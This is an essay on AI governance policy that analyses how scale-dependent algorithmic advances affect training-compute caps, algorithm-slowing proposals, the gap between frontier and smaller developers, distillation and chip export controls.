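Some proposals would limit the size of training runs. Tillman discusses one, a draft international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. At that rate a fixed cap would soon allow much more capable models, so they also propose restricting research on algorithms, a measure they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

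The cap would last longer if part of the threefold gain came from larger runs, because the cap would prevent that part. The table shows how the assumed rate affects a fixed cap.

| Yearly gain at the capped budget | Effective compute of a capped run after 5 years | Years until it is 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 times the cap | 9.8 |
| 3 | 240 times the cap | 4.2 |
| 10 | 100,000 times the cap | 2.0 |

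Tillman concludes that a cap would be more effective than its supporters estimated, and that there would be less need to restrict research. The direction of this argument is sound, but the lowest rate in the table comes from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow developers 100,000 times as much compute, enough for many scale-dependent advances to be valuable.

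Developers under a cap would also still gain from new scale-dependent advances, though the gain couldn't grow beyond its value at the capped budget. For example, a developer who first adopted mixture of experts under a cap of 10²² FLOP would still reduce the compute it needed by a factor of about 7. A single advance as large as the transformer could undo years of the cap's protection, even if algorithmic progress had been slow on average.

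The argument for a longer-lasting cap also weakens if future advances depend less on scale than past ones did. Pretraining has had two or three large scale-dependent advances so far, too few to predict the next one. If better data drives much of the recent progress, as Ho suspects, a cap on training compute would do little to slow that progress. But Ho also points to a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so some recent gains probably do depend on scale.

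Regulators could avoid relying on either view by testing new methods at the capped budget every year. This is essentially the measurement Davidson wants from companies, and it would show how fast the cap was losing its effect. Until such data exist, choosing a cap on the assumption that it will lose its effect slowly would be risky.

### Slowing algorithms while compute grows

Other proposals would let compute grow but slow the development of algorithms. For example, *AI 2040*, another plan that Tillman discusses, would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. He expects algorithmic progress to be harder to slow if the important advances depend on scale, because larger experiments would make them easier to spot.

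If compute increased a millionfold, a gain that grows as C^0.10 would become 4 times as large, and one that grows as C^0.28 would become 48 times as large. For methods already in use, forecasters can account for this growth by extrapolating from the scaling curves of current models, which include it. Methods that developers have not found, or have rejected after small tests, are harder to account for because the gain from adopting them would keep rising with compute.

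If future advances are scale-invariant, this difficulty mostly disappears. More compute would still allow more experiments, but it would not make each advance more valuable or easier to see. A cap on training runs would also lose its effect fastest under these conditions. A government choosing between the two policies therefore needs to know which kind of advance to expect, and the historical record is only a weak guide.

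### Large and small developers

A scale-dependent advance benefits large developers more than small ones, even if everyone can use it freely. Suppose one developer has 10²² FLOP, another has 10²⁵, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the fits by Gundlach and colleagues hold far beyond the range of their experiment, an LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much compute to match the smaller developer's transformer and about 47,000 times as much to match the larger developer's.

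Whether the larger developer's lead has grown depends on the measure. The table gives the reducible losses implied by the same fits.

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.33 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.9 |

The difference in loss shrinks while the ratio grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalises this problem. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with one whose spending stays constant. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

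They call a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually falls to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek because both developers approach the same limit. Most measures without a limit are meek only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

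How far apart two models look depends on whether we compare their accuracy per step or the length of the tasks they can finish. Suppose a task consists of independent steps that all have to succeed. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while a model with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance at 693 steps. If both models then cut their errors tenfold, the difference in accuracy shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the difference in task length grows from 624 steps to about 6,240. Someone who wants to hand over long projects will notice the difference between the models more and more, even though a user who checks every step will soon hardly notice it.

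Fogelson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study of LSTMs and transformers, treat a scale-dependent advance as a larger growth factor for the frontier developer. Their classification doesn't change, because it already allows the effective compute of the frontier developer and a smaller one to grow at any two exponential rates. The result is reasonable for the long run, but it doesn't establish how long smaller developers will take to catch up. They acknowledge that frontier models can pull ahead for a substantial time even on meek measures, where smaller developers eventually catch up.

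Scale dependence could make that time much longer. A developer closing a thousandfold compute gap through better algorithms alone needs 6.3 years if efficiency triples each year, but 14.7 years if efficiency at small compute budgets improves by only 60% a year. Cheaper hardware would shorten both periods. If frontier companies keep their best methods secret, smaller developers will take longer still, though Fogelson and colleagues expect them to catch up eventually on meek measures as long as some progress is shared.

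Developers of smaller, cheaper models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. Distillation, or training on the outputs of larger models, probably explains part of this. It can multiply a smaller company's effective compute severalfold, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which cites Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used it illicitly. Distillation lets small developers benefit indirectly from advances that only help in large runs. It could also weaken a cap on training runs if developers were free to train on the outputs of models that predate the cap.

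The effect of export controls on chips depends on the capability a government is worried about. If performance has no useful upper limit, restricting a rival's compute can preserve a lasting lead. But if most of the harm comes from crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon, Fogelson and colleagues expect controls only to delay the rival. Scale-dependent advances would lengthen the delay, but small developers would still cross the threshold eventually if hardware and shared algorithms kept improving.
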